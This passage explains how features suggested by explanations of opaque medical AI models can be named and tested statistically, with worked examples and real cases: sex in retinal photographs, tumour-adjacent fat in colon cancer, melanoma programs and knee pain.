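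The procedure had also been tried on a familiar feature, age. When faces were altered to look older or younger, people picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. A medical team could do the same with a familiar sign, such as yellowing of the white of the eye. If viewers don't name the yellowing, there is little point in asking them about an unknown feature.

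It is probably worth showing the medical images to both people recruited online and eye specialists. The online recruits can describe a face, but they may not have the words for a change in the iris. Eye specialists would describe it more exactly, but they may also be quicker to see a sign they learned at medical school.

The procedure can miss features, because the altered images show only what the second network can draw, and people may have no concept for some of what they see. Grooming, heavy faces and all the previously known features together accounted for only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. A medical team that names one feature will probably still be unable to name much of what its model uses.

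### Measuring it without the model

If most viewers agree that the iris gets greener as the model's prediction rises, the team needs a rule for deciding which irises count as green. For example, an iris might count if it matches shade 6 or 7 on a printed chart under a standard lamp.

Researchers shouldn't use the model to score the colour. The model's score might also depend on other things in the photograph, such as yellowing of the white of the eye, and the study would then test the model again instead of the colour. Doctors also need to be able to recognise the sign without the model.

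People may disagree about what they see even with a written rule. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's study, two people's ratings of the grooming in the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, where 1 would mean they ranked the photographs in the same order. The researchers averaged several ratings per photograph, but a clinic can't ask ten nurses to look at every patient's eyes. If two nurses often disagree, the team needs a better chart. The definition also has to stay the same across studies, unlike that of the earlobe crease, which researchers defined in nine ways.

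The nurse who judges the colour and the doctor who makes the diagnosis shouldn't know each other's findings. Otherwise one judgement could influence the other, as can happen with the ring in Wilson's disease, which counts towards the diagnosis it is supposed to predict.

The disease also needs an exact definition. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* distinguishes a test's ability to find malaria parasites in the blood from its ability to identify malaria as the cause of a patient's fever. Where many people carry the parasites without being ill, a doctor can have a correct test result and still be wrong about the cause of the fever. The eye-colour team likewise has to decide whether it wants to predict an abnormal biopsy or an illness that needs treatment.

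### Two hundred candidates

Suppose a search through a model's explanations produces 200 candidate features, none of which has anything to do with the disease. Researchers often accept a result at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would give a result at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. If they test all 200 features this way, about 10 will pass (200 × 0.05). If a journal article reports those 10 but not the 190 failures, readers will find them quite convincing.

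The same thing can happen with a single feature. If the chart has eight shades and the disease has three reasonable definitions, the team can run 24 tests. If the feature were useless and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. These tests overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. The team can avoid this by writing down one shade, one definition and one analysis in advance, preferably in a public register.

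When there really are 200 features to test, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 200 and accept only results that chance would produce less than 0.025% of the time. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or below, but it will miss many real signs. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted findings that are false.

The usual method is that of Benjamini and Hochberg. For each feature, the team calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as strong. They then rank the p-values from the smallest up. If the target rate is 10%, the limit for the smallest is 0.10 ÷ 200 = 0.0005, the limit for the next is twice that, and so on up the list. The team finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that feature and all those ranked before it. Here are the first five, with invented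 figures:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | No |

If no later feature is within its limit, the team accepts four. Under the stricter rule, it would have accepted only the top one. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways, and a more cautious version covers other cases.

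*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) applies false-discovery control to explanations of a model's output. Burns and colleagues worry about an oncologist who reads a list of genes that supposedly led a model to recommend a treatment. Because many genes are active together, the list may include some that the model ignored, and the oncologist could come to believe that the model had identified genes that drive the cancer. Their method repeatedly replaces one feature with a value that is plausible given the patient's other features, and reruns the model each time. If the output is rarely as high with a replacement as with the original value, the feature probably mattered. The method tests every feature this way, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the results.

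Burns and colleagues also give a faster version that needs only one replacement per feature. In simulations, the two versions nearly always kept the false discovery rate below the 20% target, and the highest rate was 21.2%. But both versions missed nearly all the important features in one setting, where the features were correlated and the model's output changed in jumps. They also depend on realistic replacements. In a photograph of an airship, the program replaced a patch of sky with unconvincing filler, and the test then selected the sky as important.

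These tests limit only the risk of being wrong about the model. Even if eye colour passes, it may be a shortcut, so the team still has to test it on patients and correct separately for the number of features they test.

The feature must be tested in patients the model did not learn from. If green eyes were unusually common among the sick patients in the training data by chance, the model would have learned that coincidence, and a count in the same patients would only find it again. Even a very strict significance level doesn't help much, because the search selected the feature for looking strong in these data. Burns and colleagues point out that anyone who picks the features with the largest effects will also tend to overestimate those effects, so the training data give too high a figure even for a real sign.

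Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases and didn't touch them until the journal had accepted their article. They had run many models while writing it, and could have ended up choosing whatever happened to suit the data they kept looking at. They made sure that nobody appeared in both sets, and they included the most recent six months of arrests in the set-aside cases. The main findings held up. A hospital can set aside patients in the same way, but if its camera gives everyone's eyes a greenish cast, the photos of those patients will have it too, so the team also needs patients from other clinics.

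### A likelihood ratio of 3

Suppose the team has done all this and examined 10,000 new patients. These numbers, like the others in the eye-colour example, are invented.

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the eye colour | 30 | 490 | 520 |
| Does not | 170 | 9,310 | 9,480 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The colour occurs in 30 of the 200 sick patients, which is 15%, and in 490 of the 9,800 others, which is 5%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

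likelihood ratio = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

The colour is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Chance could easily have shifted this ratio a little in a sample of this size, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 2.1 to 4.2. The whole range is above 1, the ratio for a feature that is equally common in both groups.

But only 30 of the 520 people with the colour are ill, or 5.8%. The share is small because the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of disease, which were low to start with. *Likelihood ratios* calls the starting figure the pre-test probability. For someone who hasn't been examined yet, it is about the share of people who have the disease, which here is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 49, or a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 49) = 5.8%.

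Medical students learn a rule of thumb that a positive result rules a disease in if the test is highly specific, meaning that few healthy people test positive. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* challenges this rule. For example, if the test is whether someone has a particular eye colour, only 5% of healthy people test positive, but 94% of the people who test positive are healthy, because there are so many more healthy people than people with the disease.

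*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* classes a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5 as a small increase in the likelihood of disease, and one above 10 as a large and often conclusive increase. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* reports that people commonly consider only tests with a ratio of 3 or more for a positive diagnosis, so eye colour would just meet that threshold.

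A doctor who notices the colour in a patient with no symptoms can reasonably ask a few more questions or order a cheap, safe test. She can't diagnose the disease or start treatment on the basis of the colour alone. She also can't reassure a patient who doesn't have the colour, since 170 of the 200 sick patients didn't have it, and its absence lowers the chance of disease only from 2% to 1.8%.

The colour could matter more in a patient who already has suspicious symptoms. If his chance of having the disease is 40%, the odds are 2 to 3, and the colour raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. That might justify a biopsy, but the calculation assumes the likelihood ratio is also 3 among patients with symptoms. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* warns that likelihood ratios vary with the setting, earlier tests, and the patient's age and sex. The team should therefore measure the ratio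 in the kind of patient the doctor will use it on.

To save money, the team might instead recruit 200 people with the disease and 200 without it. They would then expect to find the colour in 30 of the sick and 10 of the healthy, which again gives a ratio of 3. But 30 of the 40 people with the colour, or 75%, would now be ill. The figure is this high only because the team chose a sample in which half the people have the disease, and a doctor who applied it to her own patients would alarm many healthy people.

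### Confounding by clinic

A feature can have a likelihood ratio well above 1 and still be useless in every clinic that took part in the study. This happens when something else, which statisticians call a confounder, is related to both the feature and the disease. Suppose two clinics pool their patients, with these invented figures:

| | Patients | Ill | Ill, with the colour | Not ill, with the colour | Likelihood ratio |
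|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 100 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 1 |
| Clinic B | 8,000 | 80 | 4 of 80 (5%) | 396 of 7,920 (5%) | 1 |
| Both | 9,000 | 180 | 24 of 180 (13.3%) | 576 of 8,820 (6.5%) | about 2 |

Clinic A might be a specialist hospital in a region where the eye colour is common, and clinic B an ordinary practice elsewhere. Most of the sick patients come from A, where both sick and healthy people are more likely to have the colour, and most of the healthy patients come from B. So the colour helps to predict which clinic a patient attends, and the clinic helps to predict the disease. A doctor in either clinic already knows which clinic the patient attends, so she learns nothing more about the disease from the patient's eye colour.

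A bigger study of the same kind wouldn't help. With ten times as many patients from each clinic, the pooled ratio would still be about 2, and the researchers would be more confident in it.

Researchers should compare sick and healthy patients within each clinic and then combine the results, or match each sick patient with a healthy one from the same clinic. Either method controls for confounding by clinic, but the patients may still differ in other ways. Ancestry is an obvious candidate, because eye colour and many inherited diseases both vary with it. If ancestry explains the whole association between eye colour and the disease, a doctor who already knows a patient's ancestry learns nothing more about his risk from his eye colour.

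Naming a feature makes it easier to think of possible confounders. Once Ludwig and Mullainathan had identified grooming, they could ask whether it was a proxy for drug problems, mental illness or poverty. They used drug arrests as a measure of drug problems, had people rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and poverty, and found that the association remained after adjusting for all three. A team that knew only that "something in the iris" mattered would have little idea which confounders to test. Even with a named feature, a team can adjust only for things that somebody thought of and recorded.

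### Added value over existing tests

Doctors usually have other information about a patient, so a real sign of disease may still add nothing new. Suppose doctors already use a blood test that is positive in 160 of the 200 patients with the disease and 980 of the 9,800 people without it. Of the 1,140 people who test positive, 14% have the disease. Would examining their eyes as well help identify which of them are ill?

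We can't determine this from the earlier table. In both of the invented possibilities below, the colour occurs in 30 sick patients and 490 others overall.

| Among people with a positive blood test | If the colour is unrelated to the blood result | If the colour reflects the same thing as the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with the colour | 24 of 160 | 29 of 160 |
| Not ill, with the colour | 49 of 980 | 175 of 980 |
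| Chance of disease for those with the colour | 24 of 73 (33%) | 29 of 204 (14%) |

If the colour is unrelated to the blood result within each group, it raises a patient's chance of disease from 14% to 33%, and a doctor might well order a biopsy sooner. If the colour and the blood test both reflect the same thing, such as a substance building up in the body, the chance stays at 14% and the doctor can ignore the colour once she has the blood result. The colour's likelihood ratio across all 10,000 patients is 3 in both cases, so the team has to record each patient's blood result as well as the colour to tell them apart.

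The comparison should include what doctors know but can't put into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society to predict judges' decisions from photographs. In a small sample of 360 predictions, the staff's predictions accounted for 1.65% of the variation in the decisions and the network's for 1.66%. Together they accounted for 3.38%, slightly more than the sum, so the two sets of predictions seem to reflect different information. A medical team could ask doctors to write down how likely they think the disease is before anyone mentions eye colour, and then check whether adding eye colour makes their estimates more accurate.

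### Diagnostic studies and trials of patient outcomes

All these calculations use data from a diagnostic study, in which researchers record the new sign and use the best available method to determine who has the disease. If the team wants to claim that using the sign affects patient outcomes, it needs a trial that compares outcomes when doctors use the sign and when they don't.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
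|---|---|
| The model's output depends on eye colour | Tests on the model |
| The colour is more common in people with the disease | Diagnostic study |
| The colour adds to the blood test | Diagnostic study that records both |
| The colour works as a sign in other clinics | Diagnostic study in those clinics |
| Patients do better when doctors check for the colour | Trial of patient outcomes |

A diagnostic study can overestimate how strongly the colour indicates disease if doctors look harder for the disease in people with the colour. Suppose they find all 30 sick patients who have the colour but only 85 of the 170 who don't, and record the other 85 as healthy. The colour now seems to occur in 30 of 115 sick patients, or 26%, and still in about 5% of those recorded as healthy. The missed cases raise the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 5.3. The team should therefore use the same method to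 establish the diagnosis whether or not a patient has the colour.

Even a perfect diagnostic study doesn't show that patients benefit from the test. If doctors did a biopsy on all 520 people with the colour, and 1% of biopsies caused a serious complication, about five people would be harmed, nearly all of them healthy. The 30 sick people would benefit only if treating them earlier works better than waiting for symptoms. To find out whether the benefit outweighs the harm, researchers could randomly assign some clinics to check eye colour and others to carry on as before, then compare deaths, disability and complications over several years.

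Such a trial is expensive, and sometimes the team can do without it. If the colour only helps doctors decide whose biopsy to do first, among patients who would all have had one anyway, using it adds little risk of harm. The same goes for a sign that replaces an equally accurate test in the same patients, when earlier trials have shown that treating them works. But if checking for the colour would send healthy people for biopsies they would not otherwise have had, a likelihood ratio isn't enough to justify the check.

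## Medical features found by explaining models

Robbins's eye-colour example is hypothetical, but researchers have taken a few real features through some of these steps. The two best-documented cases concern the retina and colon cancer. In both, an opaque model made a prediction that surprised specialists or added to what they could already predict, and researchers then used explanations of the model to look for features visible to humans.

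### A patient's sex in photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including its blood vessels, the fovea (a small pit that provides the sharpest vision) and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists study these photographs for signs of disease, but they didn't know how to tell from one whether the patient was a man or a woman. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that a neural network could. Given a man's photograph and a woman's, it would rank the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97).

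Doctors have easier ways to find out a patient's sex, but the result was interesting because specialists had evidently been overlooking signs of it in retinal images they see every day. The retina may therefore also contain signs of disease that they haven't noticed.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then came close, with a score of 0.93. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs at first, but in only 78.6% of photographs from another source.

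The first explanations of these networks emphasised different parts of the eye, and none showed an ophthalmologist what to look for there. Heat maps from Poplin's team highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. For Korot's network, the region around the fovea stood out.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn such explanations into features that people could use. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes; Google had about 540 times as many. The network scored 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on those from a public collection. Both scores are modest but clearly better than chance.

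They then applied two explanation methods. Heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. The second method altered photographs to make the network more confident that the eye was a man's or a woman's. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like extra blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper, while the discs in the "female" versions faded. Delavari and colleagues used these results only as inspiration for 14 hypotheses, four about the optic disc and its surroundings and ten about the vessels, each specific enough that a measurement could contradict it.

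The measurements were made independently of the network that had learned to tell men from women. An ophthalmologist supervised the outlining of the optic disc, and separate software traced the vessels. Nine of the 14 hypotheses held up in 100 new photographs, compared with about one expected by chance. The team then tested those nine on 400 more photographs, and five held up after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of tests. The table gives men's and women's averages for some of the measurements.

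| Measurement | First 100 photographs (men, women) | Next 400 photographs (men, women) | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where vessels fork or end | 371, 327 | 349, 333 | Yes |
| Vessel branches | 379, 329 | 351, 335 | Yes |
| Share of the upper outer retina covered by vessels | 14.7%, 13.8% | 14.2%, 13.9% | Yes |
| Brightness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.652, 0.670 | 0.669, 0.682 | Yes |
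| Relative area of the optic disc | 0.117, 0.105 | 0.110, 0.107 | No |

The fifth confirmed difference was the total length of the vessels, which was greater in men. Most of the ideas about the optic disc failed, although the altered photographs had consistently shown a more prominent disc in men.

The differences that held up in the second test were also smaller, as the strongest results of a search usually are when retested. Men had 44 more forks and end points than women in the first test and 17 more in the second. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who compared a man's eye with a woman's and always guessed that the one with more forks and end points was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

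There are reasons for caution even about the five. All 500 test photographs came from one hospital's archive, so the study can't show whether the differences hold elsewhere. The photographs also came from only about 367 patients, so some people contributed both eyes. A person's two eyes tend to be alike, and a simple comparison that counts them as separate evidence makes the results look a little more certain than they are. One of the five only just passed the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

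Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the features. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of fundus photographs and asked which was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time before training, no better than guessing, and 65.9% of the time after about 15 minutes of training. A group of 31 people who had never worked with fundus photographs improved similarly, from 52.0% to 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' experience apparently gave them no advantage because the hard part was knowing what to look for.

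Some of the improvement may have come from practice. As well as a description of the features, the training included 50 pairs with the right answers, from which participants could have learned other patterns. Comparison with a group that practised without the description would have shown how much the description helped.

The ophthalmologists had to choose between a man's eye and a woman's in each pair, so their 66% can be compared directly with the networks' scores. They did about as well as the network that had suggested the features, and far worse than Google's, which would have got 97% of such pairs right. So Google's network either used other features that nobody has named or made much better use of the same ones.

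Researchers may not have needed an explanation to find differences like these. Yamashita and colleagues knew from the accuracy of Google's network alone that men's and women's retinal photographs differ. They then compared about 40 measurements in the photographs, chosen from what clinicians already knew about the retina. They found several differences, and a formula that combined them identified sex correctly 77.9% of the time. They didn't correct for testing so many measurements, so some of the differences may be due to chance. As DeGrave notes, it is also unclear whether the networks use the same features.

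Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown their method to be useful in the clinic. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), some of the same researchers moved closer to a medical question, using explained networks to look for differences between men and women in how diabetes damages the retina. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity and severity of the disease, so that a network couldn't rely on differences in these factors to tell the sexes apart.

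### Fat beside the tumour in colon cancer

When a surgeon removes a tumour from the bowel, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. The tumour's stage depends on how deep it has grown and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. In stage II it has not reached them, and in stage III it has. Most stage III patients get chemotherapy. Only a small share of stage II patients benefit from it, and doctors have trouble identifying them.

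Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a model to predict which patients would die of colorectal cancer. They used slides from 3,652 stage II and III cases at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. They trained one network to locate the tumour on each slide and a second to estimate the patient's risk. The second network learned from survival data, and nobody specified which features of the tumour mattered. On two groups of patients not used in training, the model scored 0.70 and 0.69 at predicting deaths from the cancer within five years. Among stage II patients in the more recent group, 86% of those it rated low-risk survived the disease for five years, compared with 57% of those rated high-risk.

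The team first checked whether the model's scores just reflected what pathologists already record, such as the tumour's depth and how abnormal its cells look. Nine known factors, including the patient's age and sex, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the scores.

To find out what else was involved in the model's score, the researchers divided the tumours into small square patches and sorted the patches into 200 groups, using a separate network that judges how similar two images look. They then measured how much of each patient's tumour fell into each group and calculated how well those amounts predicted the score. The 200 groups together accounted for 73% of the variation in the score in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the groups accounted for about 60%.

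Three pathologists then examined samples from the ten groups and described what the patches in each had in common. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed small clumps of fairly abnormal cancer cells next to a lot of fat. The team named this the tumour adipose feature, or TAF ("adipose" means fatty).

A link between TAF and the model's scores doesn't prove that the model used TAF. For a more direct test, the team ran the model on individual patches. Those with TAF got an average risk score of 2.76. The next-highest group averaged 0.97, and patches where cancer had invaded small vessels, a well-known bad sign, averaged 1.03. Something in the TAF patches very likely raised their scores, though it may not have been the fat.

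Another of the ten groups consisted of blurred parts of the slides. In the first set of patients, more blur was associated with lower scores, perhaps because the blurred patches also tended to show less dangerous-looking tumour. The association was not significant in the second set. Someone who had only the list of ten groups and their weights might have mistaken the effect of poor scanner focus for a biological feature.

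Tumour depth could confound the link between TAF and survival. The bowel wall has fat on its outer side, so a tumour that touches fat has often grown through most of the wall, and doctors already know that deep tumours are dangerous. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore looked only at tumours in one depth category, T3, and found that TAF still predicted survival. They suggest several possible reasons, including obesity, an effect of fat cells on the cancer, and an irregular edge where the tumour is spreading, but didn't test them.

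Computer-measured TAF alone predicted death within five years almost as well as the whole model in the more recent patients (0.682 against 0.686), and somewhat less well than the model in the earlier group (0.661 against 0.698).

People could also recognise TAF. Five members of the research group judged 200 patches, which are tiny squares of tissue, and half of the patches showed TAF. The two pathologists classified 87.0% and 90.5% correctly, and the three members without training in this kind of pathology did slightly better, at 90.0% to 95.5%. But in practice a pathologist has to make one judgement about a whole tumour.

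### Scoring the new feature under a microscope

L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether pathologists could do that. Two pathologists studied examples of TAF from the first study and practised on archived cases. They then used an ordinary microscope to examine glass slides from 258 patients treated in Monza, Italy, between 2013 and 2015. They worked separately and didn't know the patients' outcomes. For each tumour, they recorded whether TAF was absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

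They chose the same one of the four categories in 72% of cases. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether TAF was widespread, which gives a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pathologists routinely report whether they see cancer in small vessels on standard slides, but their kappa for that sign is only 0.23 to 0.28.

The researchers compared the patients' death rates using a hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, patients with the feature are dying at twice the rate of the comparison group. These figures account for cancer stage and cover deaths from any cause.

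| Amount of TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 (for comparison) | |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46 to 1.78 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23 to 2.85 |

Of the 63 patients with widespread TAF, 25 died within two years, compared with 32 of the other 195. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and several known features of the tumour, the hazard ratio for widespread TAF was 1.79.

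The main prespecified analysis counted TAF as present if it was widespread or in several places. The hazard ratio was 1.55, which was unlikely to be due to chance. But the cutoff seems to have been wrong, since patients with TAF in several places did no worse in the table than patients without it. The comparison of the four categories was also planned, so the "widespread" threshold didn't come from a long search. It should still be tested by itself in other patients.

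The evidence about deaths from the cancer itself is weaker. TAF is a feature of the tumour, so it ought to predict those deaths best. The main analysis gave a higher hazard ratio for them, 1.86, but the plausible range ran from 0.95 to 3.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Only 36 of the 123 deaths counted as deaths from colon cancer, partly because the researchers required a record that the cancer had spread or worsened. For widespread TAF, the hazard ratio was 2.29, and the lower end of the range was just above 1.

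TAF came from an opaque model and was given a name, and two pathologists in a different country then looked for it under a microscope without the model. This is probably the clearest example so far of the process that Robbins described with eye colour. The second study was not fully independent, because several members of the original team also worked on it. The two pathologists had also trained together, so they may have agreed more than two strangers would.

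The studies also don't show whether a doctor should give a patient with widespread TAF more chemotherapy. Her outlook is worse than average, but chemotherapy might help her no more than anyone else. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the treatment, ideally in a randomised trial. Past treatment may have affected the survival figures too, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Wulczyn and colleagues list this as a weakness of their study.

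### A similar sign that pathologists found without a model

Meanwhile, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had noticed a very similar feature by looking at slides. In some tumours, cancer cells at the advancing edge touch fat cells directly, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. They called these areas Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas, or SARIFA. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* dates the first reports of SARIFA and TAF to the same year.

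Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, examined 175 of the published TAF patches and found direct contact between cancer and fat in 117 of them (67%). All 25 of the most typical patches showed this contact, and none of the 125 patches without TAF did.

In many of the other TAF patches, a thin strip of tissue separated the cancer from the fat. In some, only mucus from the tumour touched the fat, and a few showed inflamed tissue or small clusters of nerve cells that only looked like cancer. This is a drawback of having a computer group patches by appearance, because it can match them on similarities unrelated to the disease.

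Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 tumours in which the cancer did not directly touch fat, and found TAF in 45 of them. Overall survival looked slightly worse in those 45 patients than in the other 93, but the difference was not significant. Direct contact may therefore be what makes TAF a bad sign, and "cancer near fat" may be only a rough description of it, though the study was too small to settle this. It is also unclear whether the original model was sensitive to contact or only to nearness. Researchers could test this by altering images so that a thin strip of tissue separates the cancer from the fat, and checking whether the risk score falls.

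The pathologists' definition is easier to apply than TAF's. A tumour meets it if at least one gland of cancer cells, or a group of at least five cancer cells, touches fat. For TAF, nobody has defined how close to fat counts as "near".

There is now much more evidence for the sign that people found unaided. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined the published studies. Across seven groups with 5,932 patients, the hazard ratio for death from the cancer was 1.77 (plausible range 1.55 to 2.01) after adjusting for other risk factors. The results were similar across groups. But every study used stored samples from past patients, and Reitsam was first or joint first author of three of the six papers that supplied the data. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues call for studies that follow new patients.

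Two groups reached nearly the same sign by different routes, which is a good reason to think it is real. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used deep learning to predict whether colon cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The group of patches most strongly linked to spread also contained fat, which was inflamed and had occasional cancer cells in it. But when Reitsam and colleagues examined 35 of the published patches for their 2024 comparison, only 11 showed direct contact between cancer and fat, so this may be a related sign and not the same one. They also mention a model for predicting survival that seemed to depend mostly on the connective tissue around the tumour.

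The coincidence also makes it harder to credit the model with a discovery that people couldn't have made. Pathologists could see cancer cells touching fat for as long as they had looked at stained slides. The model's contribution was to draw attention to this feature, which some pathologists in Augsburg had already noticed.

### Counterfactual images of skin and eyes

Sorting patches works well for colon slides because the important feature can fit inside one patch. In a photograph of a mole, several features may overlap, and others, such as the overall colour, affect the whole picture. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to investigate five programs that judge whether a skin lesion is melanoma, including two smartphone apps.

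For each photograph, an image-generating network produced two altered versions, one that the program would classify as benign and one as malignant. Earlier versions of this technique sometimes changed features that did not affect the program's output, which would have misled anyone viewing the results. DeGrave and colleagues modified the training so that the generator learned to change only what affected the output. Two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs separately and in random order. They first recorded which image looked more like melanoma, then described how the two differed.

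Dermatologists themselves use many of the differences, such as darker pigment, more colours and an irregular network of pigment lines. But the programs also responded to things outside the lesion. The dermatologists noted pinker skin, hairs and brown spots in the background, and the colour balance of the whole photograph.

DeGrave and colleagues call the background features "potentially undesirable". Colour balance almost certainly is, because it depends on the camera and the lighting. The brown spots are harder to judge. Sunlight causes many such spots and raises the risk of melanoma, so a dermatologist might reasonably take them into account. But the melanoma photographs in the training data may have come from older patients, who have more spots. We can't tell from the images alone whether the link reflects sun exposure or age. That would require comparing patients of the same age from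 the same clinics, with and without melanoma, which was outside the scope of DeGrave and colleagues' study of the programs.

None of the five programs did well on a set of photographs that was new to them and included a wide range of skin tones. This makes them poor guides to undiscovered signs of melanoma, because a feature used by an inaccurate program is less likely to be a good sign than one used by an accurate program. Testing such a feature is therefore harder to justify.

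In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Oran Lang and colleagues at Google focused more on discovery. They made counterfactual images for eight prediction tasks, using photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Each set of images showed one attribute growing stronger or weaker. A panel with experts from different fields then discussed what each attribute was and why it might predict the outcome. Some attributes were signs doctors already knew, some probably reflected how people live or how the data arose, and a few were new but biologically plausible. Lang and colleagues present the last group as hypotheses for other studies to test.

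A panel has an advantage over two dermatologists, since a specialist in eyes may not think of an explanation involving make-up or how a hospital selects its patients. But panel members can also persuade each other too readily that a biological explanation is right. The earlobe crease also seemed plausible enough to test, and it turned out to be of little use.

### Knee pain without a named feature

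Sometimes a model shows that an image contains useful information that nobody has identified. Emma Pierson and colleagues reported such a case in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. Doctors grade knee arthritis on X-rays with a scale developed in the 1950s from British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays get the same grade. One possible explanation was that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

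Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays alone, rather than to copy the doctors' grades. The standard grades accounted for only 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the difference therefore corresponded to something visible in the knee that the grades had missed.

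They didn't identify what that something was, so a radiologist who reads the paper can't look for it in her X-rays, and a surgeon can't describe it to a patient. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that a low grade means the knee isn't the cause of the pain. That could affect care, because doctors use the grades to help decide who should have a knee replacement. But the finding is about the limits of the grading scale rather than a new sign of disease.

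As with Yamashita's measurements of the retina, the model's accuracy was informative by itself. But once ophthalmologists knew there was something to find, they had a list of things to measure, whereas most of the obvious candidates in the knee are already in the grading scale.

### The searches that nobody reports

These cases are a poor guide to how often explanations lead to discoveries, because researchers rarely publish failed searches. A team that recognises nothing in its heat maps will probably publish its model's accuracy and leave the heat maps out. If the heat maps show only familiar signs, the team may include one to reassure readers. Nobody has counted these attempts, so we don't know what proportion of the suggested features turn out to be real.

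Delavari and colleagues are unusually informative because they list all 14 hypotheses, including the nine that failed. But we can infer little about medicine in general from their success rate of five in 14. They chose to study sex because hospitals nearly always record it, about half of patients are in each group, and larger networks had already predicted it from the photographs. A team looking for early signs of a rare disease has none of these advantages.

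The colon cancer studies began with 200 groups of patches, and only TAF went on to a study with new patients. Wulczyn and colleagues mention that other patch groups also seemed to predict survival. TAF had the strongest link to the model's scores, but it was also easy to recognise and describe in a few words. An equally important feature that was hard to recognise or describe would have been much less likely to get a name and a second study. The published cases are therefore skewed towards features that are easy to see, which may be the ones people were most likely to notice without a model.

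Studies with disappointing results may be missing even for a sign with as much support as SARIFA. The 2026 analysis didn't include a test for this because there were too few studies for the test to be reliable.

Companies also have a commercial reason to announce successes. In January 2026 Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, and the biotechnology company Prima Mente announced that they had found a new class of blood markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model. They said the model, which analyses loose DNA fragments in the blood, relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. Other laboratories can measure those lengths, so the claim is testable, but it is the companies' account of their own product.

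As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker discovered by deep learning that pathologists used routinely. The table shows how far each case has progressed. It includes SARIFA, which was found without a model, for comparison.

| Feature | Suggested by a model or its explanation | Named | Confirmed on new patients | Used in care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
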